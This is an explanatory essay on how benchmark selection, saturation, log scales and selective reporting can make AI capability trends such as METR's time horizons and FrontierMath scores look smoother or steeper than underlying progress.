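# How selection, reporting and optimization can produce smooth AI capability trends

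## What is an AI capability trend, and when is it an artifact?

An AI capability trend is a line or curve that analysts fit to a measure of what AI models can do, plotted against the models' release dates or the computing power used to train them. Researchers, investors and policymakers use these trends to judge how fast the field is moving and to forecast its progress over the next few years. Many of the trends are strikingly regular. Steady progress in the models may explain some of that regularity, but some of it may be an artifact, which is a feature of the trend that comes from how people chose, reported or fitted the data rather than from how capability changed.

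The best-known charts are benchmark charts, time-horizon charts and scaling charts. Benchmark charts plot models' scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, against release date. The research group Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and plots that. Time-horizon charts come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They plot the length of software task that each model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, against release date. Scaling charts plot models' loss (their average error in predicting the next piece of text) against training compute instead of release date, and the formula for such a line is called a neural scaling law.

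### Why a straight line persuades

The most obvious use of a regular trend line is to extend it, but a single benchmark rarely lasts long enough for that. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, models master a new test almost as soon as it appears, someone writes a harder one, and the scores on the two tests are not comparable. METR's chart instead used a single scale, on which OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of about two seconds and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) had one of about 50 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the chart, extended the line and projected a horizon of more than one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. It warned that the result depends on whether the tasks resemble real work and whether the trend holds. The AI Futures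 Project, a forecasting group, nonetheless called the measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs" (quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*).

People also treat regularity as evidence that the measure is sound. The reasoning is roughly that noise would scatter the points, so if they line up, something steady must lie behind them. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in an April 2026 New York Times article, reprinted by The Indian Express, that her team had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line". The article compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-standing observation about the density of components on computer chips.

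Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the model estimates each horizon from an AI's successes and failures, and that release dates are used only to plot the results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, make the same point about the method behind the Epoch index, which yields a roughly linear rise at the frontier without any information about time or compute. So the fitting step did not directly make these trends straight over time. Dates can still affect the trends indirectly, because the people who write tests know what current models can do, and they tend to introduce harder tests once models score near the top of the old ones.

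Nguyen and Fithian also resist comparing the time horizon trend with Moore's law or with the Keeling Curve, the record of rising carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Those charts show physical quantities, whereas a time horizon is a statistical estimate that changes when the same test results are analyzed differently.

### How steady progress turns into an S-curve

A small model of what a test score is makes the problem concrete. It comes from item response theory, the branch of statistics that testing bodies use to score exams. Suppose that an AI model has a latent ability θ, an unobserved quantity that its scores reflect, and that a task has a difficulty d on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the task is then

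P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so a task's difficulty is the ability needed to succeed half the time. The number a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. Ho and colleagues apply the same formula to whole benchmarks. In their version, a reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty, so a benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a shallower curve than one whose tasks are all about equally hard.

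Now let ability rise by exactly one unit a year, with a = 1, and give every model the same benchmark.

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Expected score | Gain over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | – |
| 1 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
| 2 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 3 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 4 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 5 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 6 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
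| 7 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 8 | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

The rise in ability is real and perfectly steady. An analyst who had only the first four rows would see the score multiply by about 2.6, then 2.5, then 2.3, and might reasonably call the growth exponential. An analyst who started at year 5 would see gains shrink by half or more each year and might conclude that progress had stalled. Both would be correct that the models improved, but the apparent acceleration and slowdown come from the benchmark.

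The flat stretch at the bottom of the curve is the floor. Ho and colleagues give the example of the first GPT and GPT-2, which would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. The flat stretch at the top is the ceiling, and a benchmark is saturated when the leading models are so close to it that their scores no longer distinguish them. For example, if two models score 96% and 98%, their abilities differ by 0.71 units in the formula. In the middle of the curve, the same gap would separate scores of 50% and 67%. Near the ceiling, it amounts to two tasks on a hundred-task benchmark, where chance alone moves each score by a point or two.

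A test's real floor and ceiling are seldom 0% and 100%. Random guessing scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and faulty questions can keep even an excellent model below 100%. If the floor is 25% and the ceiling is 95%, the curve is steepest at 60%, and a model that scores 30% is only slightly better than guessing.

### Log axes and doubling times

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal differences. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal ratios, so the step from one minute to two takes up as much room as the step from one hour to two. If a quantity H starts at H₀ and doubles every T days, then after t days

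H = H₀ × 2^(t/T), and therefore log₂ H = log₂ H₀ + t/T

The right-hand side is a straight line in t with slope 1/T, so a straight line on a log axis means exponential growth with doubling time T. Small changes in the line's angle can mean large changes in yearly growth. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put the horizon's doubling time since GPT-2 at 196 days, or growth of about 3.6 times a year. The New York Times article gave a doubling time of three to four months for the most recent models, which would be growth of between 8 and 16 times a year.

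A log axis also makes it easy to forget that "exponential" describes a scale as much as it describes progress. Ho and colleagues found frontier ability rising by about 0.55 of their units a year, in a straight line. They then compared their ability scores with METR's horizons and found a good fit (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect) with the conversion

time horizon = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

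Applying that conversion to the straight line makes the horizon grow by a factor of about 7.6 a year. The calculation in their footnote gives a doubling time of about four months, though their main text gives around five. Progress across the same models is therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other.

One might hope that the test results themselves would settle which scale is the true one. They cannot. Put u = exp(θ) and v = exp(d), and the formula for success becomes

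P = uᵃ / (uᵃ + vᵃ)

This predicts the same score for every model on every task, but if θ rises linearly, u rises exponentially. Choosing θ is conventional and convenient, but the data don't favor either scale. The zero and unit of θ are also arbitrary. Ho and colleagues fix them by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of zero and a slope of one.

### Level, slope, shape and smoothness

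A trend has a level (how high the line sits), a slope (how fast it rises), a shape (linear, exponential, S-shaped) and a smoothness (how closely the points follow the line). Any of these can be an artifact while the others are sound, so "is this trend an artifact?" is too coarse a question.

Level is probably the most fragile of them for time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the whole line on a log axis without changing its slope. The shift still matters to forecasters. At a doubling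 time of 196 days, a factor of 2.3 moves the date at which the line crosses any given threshold by about eight months.

An error changes a trend's slope when it affects some models more than others. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its own fitting procedure cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. As a simplified example, suppose a line joining two models doubles every 196 days, and the correction cuts only the later model's horizon, by the full 20%. If the models are six years apart, the doubling time lengthens to about 202 days. If they are one year apart, it lengthens to about 237 days. Claims about recent acceleration rest on short stretches of the trend, so they are the most vulnerable to this kind of error.

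Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined internal data at Anthropic and found that the company's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed roughly 80% of its overall estimate of the speed-up to the use of AI in the company's research, but stressed that this share was very uncertain. It also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Unusually slow earlier growth would inflate the measured acceleration, because the acceleration is the ratio of the later growth rate to the earlier one.

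The table above shows an artifact of shape on a single benchmark. Nguyen and Fithian report a subtler one in METR's 228 tasks. Tasks that take humans longer are harder for AI models, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty is nearly flat. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look identical on the chart.

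Some of a trend's smoothness comes from the scale of the chart. Going from two seconds to 50 minutes is a factor of 1,500, or between ten and eleven doublings. On a logarithmic chart covering that range, a 20% error moves a point by about 3% of the vertical axis. Points can therefore appear to sit on the line even when the estimates are off by enough to matter a great deal in a comparison of two models. Smoothness can also change while the slope stays the same. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, the refitted trend had the same doubling time of 196 days, but the points were slightly further from a straight line. The agreement in doubling time is a little less impressive than it sounds, because both fits used the old estimates for the three earliest models.

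### Selection, reporting and optimization

Artifacts get into a trend at different stages, and it helps to keep the stages apart because the remedies differ.

Selection determines which tasks and models enter the data. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that machine-graded pass/fail tests favour well-defined tasks over messy real work. METR's figures partly support this. Second Thoughts reports that, on METR's 16-point messiness scale, the longer tasks in the original study averaged 3.2 and none exceeded 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. This alone shows only that the measured time horizon may be too high for ordinary work. Whether the slope is also distorted depends on whether models improve more slowly at messy tasks. The choice of models matters too. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model put the company's acceleration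 at 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

Reporting is the choice of which existing results to publish. A developer that runs twenty benchmarks and announces only the eight with the largest gains has not falsified anything, but a trend built from those eight will be steeper than one built from all twenty. Developers can also withhold evidence for reasons other than making their results look better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment's conclusion on trust, though it may well be correct.

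Optimization changes the models themselves. The New York Times article says OpenAI and Anthropic fought to outdo each other's time-horizon scores, and a company that wants a higher score can train for the kind of task that raises it. The score is then accurate, because the models have become better at those tasks. The trend becomes an artifact when a reader takes it as a measure of some wider ability that has risen less, or not at all. Ho and colleagues found signs of such specialization in the errors of their fit. Anthropic's Claude models did better than their general ability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several of them did worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They call this weak evidence. Specialization can also hide progress, since a developer that shifts its attention from images to code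 will flatten its trend on the image benchmark even if its models are improving faster than before.

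## Can a series of saturating benchmarks create the appearance of steady progress?

A single benchmark saturates too soon to track progress over many years, so any long-term account has to combine several. The resulting series usually looks orderly, because models score poorly on each benchmark at first, improve until they reach the top, and then do the same on a harder one. This happens partly because benchmark makers pick tasks that current models fail. Models have to improve to produce this pattern, but it can look much the same whether their progress is fast, slow or uneven.

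### How one benchmark replaces another

Benchmarks are replaced so routinely that *Dynatask* (2022), a software framework for building them, supports revising them as models saturate the original version. In 2018, the creators of the GLUE tests of language understanding thought that solving them was beyond the methods of the day, yet models saturated GLUE within a year, as Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recall in *Dynabench*. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites a figure of eighteen months for models to pass human performance on its successor, SuperGLUE. Mathematics tests have also given way to harder ones. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* recounts how OpenAI's researchers celebrated, five years ago, when a model scored 55% on grade-school problems on which children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%. The SAT came next, then high-school competitions,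 and now unsolved research problems.

The low starting scores are deliberate. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, designs every version to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). On Dynabench, Kiela and colleagues' platform, people write questions while a current model answers them, looking for ones that the model gets wrong and another person gets right. Models that scored above 90% on two older tests of whether one sentence follows from another scored no higher than 50% on the later rounds of a test built this way. Their scores were lower because the question writers had looked for what models could not do, not because the models had become worse at the skill.

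Benchmarks that models don't saturate gradually tend to be left off charts. If models solve a new one at once, there is no climb to plot, and if no model ever solves anything, the line stays at zero and chart makers have little reason to include it. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, suggests that benchmark developers first release some of the harder tasks, and work on something else if models solve them. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it also filters out the benchmarks with no climb left. He recalls that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 completely saturated some supposedly hard mathematics benchmarks when it came out, whereas GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, lasted about two years and is therefore much more useful for a long-run chart.

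Kiela and colleagues published a well-known chart of such climbs, which puts many benchmarks on one vertical axis by rescaling their scores:

plotted value = (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

Every benchmark starts at −1, its first recorded score, and reaches human level at 0, whatever its difficulty and however much the models had to improve. If the first score was 40% and humans score 90%, a model at 65% is at −0.5. Because those two points are fixed, the informative part is how long models took to reach human level, which was decades on the older benchmarks and only a few years on the newer ones. Even that comparison depends on the first score. If a benchmark's makers tried only a weak model at launch, scores will seem to rise quickly as soon as someone tries a good one.

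### What the chain fixes in advance

The formula for a test score in the previous section makes the point exact. Rearranged, it becomes

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − d)

where P is the score, θ the model's ability, d the benchmark's difficulty and a the steepness of its curve. At a score of 90% the left-hand side is ln 9, and at 10% it is −ln 9. Between those two scores, ability must therefore rise by

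2 ln 9 / a ≈ 4.4 / a

The speed of progress does not appear in this expression. A benchmark that models enter at 10% and leave at 90% covers 4.4/a units of ability whether they take six months or ten years. If ability rises at r units a year, the benchmark's lifetime in years is

L = 4.4 / (a × r)

Now suppose that three successive benchmarks all have a = 1, and that each starts to register progress exactly where the previous one stops.

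| Speed of progress on the three benchmarks | Lifetimes | Total ability covered |
|---|---|---|
| Steady: 1, 1 and 1 units a year | 4.4, 4.4 and 4.4 years | 13.2 units |
| Accelerating: 1, 2 and 4 units a year | 4.4, 2.2 and 1.1 years | 13.2 units |
| Slowing: 1, ½ and ¼ units a year | 4.4, 8.8 and 17.6 years | 13.2 units |

Stacking the three climbs and plotting their height against the number of benchmarks gives the same straight line in every case, because the height is just a count of benchmarks. The three histories differ only in their dates, so nearly all the information about speed is in how long each benchmark took to saturate.

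Models must gain 4.4/a units to get through each benchmark, so a completed benchmark is evidence of real improvement at the kind of task it tests. But adding these gains together assumes that each benchmark sits above the last on a single scale of ability. A new benchmark can start at 10% because it is harder, or because it tests something different that nobody had yet trained models to do. In the second case, its gain should not be added to the earlier ones.

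### Labels and gaps

People often describe a new benchmark as so many times harder than the old one, and that description can turn an ordinary sequence into an exponential. If every successor counts as k times harder and every benchmark lasts L years, then the difficulty that models have mastered grows by a factor of k every L years, and

doubling time = L × ln 2 / ln k

If each benchmark lasts two years and its successor is labeled "ten times harder", the labeled difficulty doubles every 7.2 months. If each successor is instead labeled twice as hard, it doubles every 24 months, even though the test results are the same. The label could have a factual basis, such as how long the tasks take people, but calling a benchmark "ten times harder" is not enough without one.

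One benchmark's range seldom begins exactly where another's ends. If two benchmarks cover the same range of ability, adding their gains together counts the same improvement twice. If there is a gap between their ranges, ability can keep rising while neither score changes much, so the chart shows a false plateau.

A gap of this kind has just opened in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that the same model scored 3% on the successor, which consists of 68 conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove them in a form that a computer can check. If the two benchmarks had equally steep curves, their difficulties would be about 7.4/a units apart. Tier 4 stops being informative 2.2/a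 above its difficulty, and the new benchmark becomes informative 2.2/a below its own, which leaves about 3/a units where neither is very informative. If models improved at a constant speed, crossing that gap would take about two-thirds as long as climbing from 10% to 90% on Tier 4. This estimate is very rough, since 3% of 68 problems is two problems. Still, someone who follows only these two scores could see progress in mathematics appear to stall right after one of its fastest runs.

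*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a study of thousands of results in image and language processing, found that scores on some individual benchmarks stagnated and then rose in a burst. This pattern could come from a real pause followed by a discovery, or from steady progress towards a group of tasks that are all about equally hard. Testing the same models on several benchmarks can help distinguish these explanations, and the statistical methods that link benchmarks into one scale rely on such testing.

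### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, made the most systematic attempt to measure saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest that anyone has observed. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated, because better models may yet separate. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the uncertainty of that gap:

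S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The saturation index S is 1 when the five models' scores tie and falls towards 0 as the scores spread out. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an S of at least 0.7, which the paper classifies as high saturation.

That share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues computed the standard error. To keep a few enormous test sets from dominating, they treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 88%. With an effective size of 20 questions, the index is 0.84, or highly saturated. With all 400, it is 0.03, and the benchmark appears unsaturated. When the researchers used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band out of five,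 although the ranking from least to most saturated remained similar (a correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that about half of all benchmarks are saturated. The index also ignores how high the scores are, so a very hard test on which the top five models all score 4% would count as highly saturated.

Benchmarks over 60 months old were saturated in 54.5% of cases, compared with 42.9% for those under 24 months old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own, but age and test set size were the most consistent predictors in a joint model. Size has an effect partly because it is included in the formula for the index.

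The paper's most surprising claim is that keeping test questions private does not prevent saturation. This may be right, because models can get better at a type of question without seeing the test. But the paper compares 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones, which is too few to rule out even a large benefit from keeping questions private.

The 190 benchmarks found in 61 reports from AI developers had to appear in at least five reports to be included in the sample. A benchmark would rarely meet that requirement if models solved it within weeks or if every model scored zero on it. The remaining benchmarks therefore probably have more similar lifetimes than benchmarks in general. Developers also stop reporting some benchmarks for their own reasons, which filters the sample further.

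### The recent histories of FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. Its scores since then come from two versions of the test and several ways of running it, although together they look like one rapid climb.

| Model | Score | Version and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 2% | Original, July 2025; API errors on 8 of 48 problems |
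| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original; run by hand in the web app, with web search |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original; 3 of 48 problems marked wrong after API errors |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original, January 2026; run by hand on the ChatGPT website |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75% | Corrected, June 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | Corrected, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | Corrected, September 2026; OpenAI's figure |

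The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch let models process ten times as much text per problem, because they were increasingly reaching the limit. Epoch then reran only some recent, high-performing models. Older models kept their scores from the lower limit, which could make progress look faster than it was.

The corrections to the problems matter more. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. The new version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 Tier 4 problems as corrected and 7 as removed. If no model could have earned credit on any of those 19, the highest possible score on the original test was 62%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% would correspond to about 61% on a clean test. Measured in units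 of ability, the rise from 61% to Claude Fable 5's 88% is more than a third smaller than the rise from 38%. This is close to a worst case, since models may have received credit on some of the faulty problems. In either case, the jump between the fifth and sixth rows of the table reflects both better models and a better test.

Tier 4's lifetime was short however it is measured. In September 2026, about 14 months after its release, the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 2026) said that AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

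ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from 2025, shows how quickly a comparison between benchmarks can go out of date. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reported that language models scored above 90% on many parts of MMLU, a general-knowledge test, but below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. It concluded that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are separate challenges. Models had already passed 20% by February, less than a year after the benchmark's release. Knowledge and reasoning may well be separate abilities, but two benchmarks of the same ability would show the same contrast if one was closer to saturation. Passing 20% marks only an early stage of progress on ARC-AGI-2, so it does not give a lifetime to compare with Tier 4's.

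ARC Prize changed the scale when it released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Models now explore small game-like environments and must work out the rules. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with a human baseline, instead of measuring the share of puzzles solved. The same percentage therefore means different things on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, and the formula for lifetimes does not carry over directly.

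A benchmark's lifetime also depends on the harness, the software that presents the task to the model and controls what it can carry over between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on one that preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. The benchmark lasted about six months on the second harness but is still in use on the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. Of that 92-point difference, 55 points separate the two models on the standard harness and 37 come from changing the harness for Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*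 (2026) had already described a threefold gain for Sol with no change to the model.

### Do shorter lifetimes mean faster progress?

Even if the heights are uninformative, one can still argue that benchmark lifetimes have been shrinking, as they would if progress were getting faster. Kiela and colleagues reported that lifetimes had fallen from decades to years. In the Epoch AI discussion, the host says that most benchmarks now last months and very good ones last a year or two. By the formula above, if the lifetime halves and everything else stays the same, r has doubled.

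Models may now start with higher scores on new benchmarks. If they start at 30% instead of 10%, they need only 3.0/a units to reach 90%, so the benchmark's lifetime falls by 31% with no change in the speed of progress. Burnham says that it used to be almost too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero, and that builders now have to be cleverer. Esposito and Zhang offer a possible reason. Their model assumes that the cost of writing a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, because fewer experts can write it, so building in years of headroom becomes very expensive. This assumption fits what builders describe. Higher starting scores don't explain FrontierMath Tier 4, however, where Grok 4 scored 2% at the start. Models had further to climb than on a benchmark that starts at 10%, and they still finished in 14 months.

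Counting only saturated benchmarks can also make benchmark lifetimes appear to shrink. Suppose benchmarks have always lasted one, two, three, four or five years with equal probability. Those released five years ago have all saturated, after three years on average. Of those released two years ago, only the ones that lasted one or two years have saturated, after 1.5 years on average. A chart of saturated benchmarks by release year would show lifetimes halving although nothing had changed. To avoid this bias, researchers can compare the share of all benchmarks released each year that saturated within a fixed period, such as twelve months.

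Akhtar and colleagues' figures come close to this, because they include benchmarks still in use. If lifetimes had stayed the same, we would expect benchmarks over five years old to be saturated far more often than those under two, yet the difference was only 12 percentage points. This suggests that newer benchmarks saturate faster, but the evidence is weak because old benchmarks that no longer separate models may have disappeared from developers' reports and so from the sample.

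Developers may also aim at new benchmarks sooner than they used to. OpenAI commissioned the harder FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, so it could aim at them before they became popular. It also had exclusive access to 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with solutions. If that access had driven the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28 than on the 20 that Epoch held back, but they did worse. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of the first group and 50% of the second, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 25% and 55% for the later model. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so these results do not exclude a small benefit from the access, but they make leaked answers an unlikely explanation for the rise in scores.

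Anthropic's models, which had no such access, rose at least as fast. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 was still below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, a few months before Fable 5 reached 88% on the corrected version. That is a very large gain, even after a generous allowance for the faulty problems. Both companies may have trained their models heavily on mathematics with checkable answers. If so, the benchmark's short lifetime is good evidence of fast progress in that kind of mathematics, but much weaker evidence about anything else.

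## What happens when only informative or favourable scores are reported?

A trend line can use only published scores, and most models have no published score on most benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public results up to May 2026 for 188 models and 316 benchmarks. They found scores for only 4,493 of the 59,408 possible model-benchmark pairs, or 7.6%. Merging near-duplicates and removing the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with scores for 23.3% of the pairs.

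Whether a model has a reported score on a benchmark depends on how old the model is, how capable it is and how well it did on that benchmark. This selection can bias the slope of a line fitted to the reported scores, and adding more scores chosen in the same way doesn't remove the bias. If half the scores were missing at random, the line would be less precise, but its slope would still be right on average.

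### Why the cells are empty

Some scores are missing because the model and the benchmark came out at different times. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but found only 42% of the possible scores. Recent models have no scores on early tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Early models have none on GPQA or SWE-bench Verified, which didn't exist when those models were released, and people seldom test old models on new benchmarks. Only 19 of the 39 models have scores on all five of his core benchmarks, so an analysis that requires all five excludes about half the models.

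Developers choose to leave other gaps. They stop reporting a benchmark once it is saturated, don't announce scores close to zero, and may leave out results that make a model look bad. An empty cell in a results table doesn't show which of these reasons applies. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Saturation is the likely reason, since several leading models exceed 90% on MMLU, but the paper warns that developers can also omit a benchmark because of strategy, cost or positioning.

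### Cutting off the ends of the curve

Dropping near-zero and near-perfect scores removes the flat parts of each benchmark's S-curve. To see the effect, take three benchmarks on which the score at time t, in years from the midpoint, is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−kt))

with k equal to 1, 2 and 4. Follow each one from four years before the midpoint to four years after it, with many evenly spaced models. Then fit one straight line to all the scores and another to only those between 10% and 90%.

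| k | Line through all scores | Time between 10% and 90% | Line through the kept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points a year, R² = 0.97 | 4.4 years | 20 points a year, R² = 0.993 |
| 2 | 18 points a year, R² = 0.90 | 2.2 years | 41 points a year, R² = 0.993 |
| 4 | 19 points a year, R² = 0.84 | 1.1 years | 82 points a year, R² = 0.993 |

A straight line fits the full set of scores worse as k rises, because the score spends more of the eight years near the floor or the ceiling. Removing the scores near the floor and ceiling makes the line fit all three curves almost perfectly and equally well, because k only stretches or squeezes the middle of a logistic curve in time. For the steepest curve, the near-perfect fit comes from discarding 86% of the period.

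The lines through the kept scores still differ in slope by a factor of four, as they should, so they show which benchmark's scores rose fastest. But they leave out the slow start and the plateau. Each line crosses 0% when the real score is already 8%, and reaches 100% when the real score is only 92%. With k = 1, scores take about a year and a half to rise from 2% to 8%, and the fitted line shows none of that rise.

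Measurement error adds a bias in the other direction. Suppose a model's true score is 8%, with a standard error of 4 points. About three in ten of its test results would exceed 10% and stay in the data, and those would average 12.6%. Similarly, if the true score were 92%, the results below 90% would stay in the data and average 87.4%. This raises the low scores and lowers the high ones, so the line is flatter than the part of the curve it is meant to describe.

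Krakauer's data show that the curve can be hard to recover from published results. He fitted straight lines and S-curves to the best scores on five benchmarks, with 7 to 10 points for each. His criterion clearly favored the straight line on the MATH benchmark, and favored it by a negligible margin on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the straight lines describe only the part of the climb that people recorded. The small number of points also favors the line, because the criterion penalizes the S-curve's extra parameters.

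### Leaving out the bad results

Omitting unflattering results can hide a slowdown even on benchmarks that are far from saturated. For example, a developer's new model might gain an average of 2 points across benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the developer publishes only the benchmarks on which the score rose, it publishes 75% of its results, with an average gain of 3.3 points. If progress then stops and the next model's average gain is zero, scores still rise on half of the benchmarks, by an average of 2.4 points. The published average gain falls by only about a quarter, even though progress has stopped completely. Readers could detect the stall from the falling share of results published, but only if they knew how many benchmarks the developer had run. Publishing the best of many privately tested variants of a model creates a similar bias.

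*GardenBench* (2026), which describes a daily test of language models, raises the concern that companies report selectively on their own models. Outsiders cannot count the results a company never published, but researchers have tracked which benchmarks appear in successive reports. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, examined 57 model cards, the documents developers publish with a new model, for the flagship models of seven companies between 2024 and 2026. They found that only a third of a card's results on agentic benchmarks, which test models on tasks that take many steps and require tools, were comparable with those for the same company's previous flagship.

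That share is very low for anyone who wants to draw a trend from model cards, but it doesn't measure concealment. Dong and colleagues required the same benchmark, version, subset and harness, so a developer that switched to a corrected version of a test would count as having broken the series.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, studied 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. They observed that once a company's models scored high on a benchmark, the company tended to report it less often or not at all for later models, though they didn't count how often this happened. Models from at least one company had passed 80% on 27 of the benchmarks. They conclude that models had surpassed nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, but their figures don't support this. Of the 25 benchmarks still below 80%, ten were released before 2025, which is more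 than a quarter of the pre-2025 benchmarks in the study.

If unpublished scores are unusually low, a method trained on published scores will overestimate them. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested such a method by hiding half of each model's known scores and predicting them from the rest of the table, with a median error of 4.6 points. Their test can't detect this problem, because somebody had chosen to publish all the scores they hid. One of the checks that Ho and colleagues ran on their ability scores, in which they dropped some of the benchmarks at random, has the same limitation.

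### The two SWE-bench audits

The best-documented case of a developer abandoning a benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks taken from real bug reports. A model passes a task if its code passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests.

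OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they found. They judged 82 of the tasks (59.4%) to have serious faults. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults.

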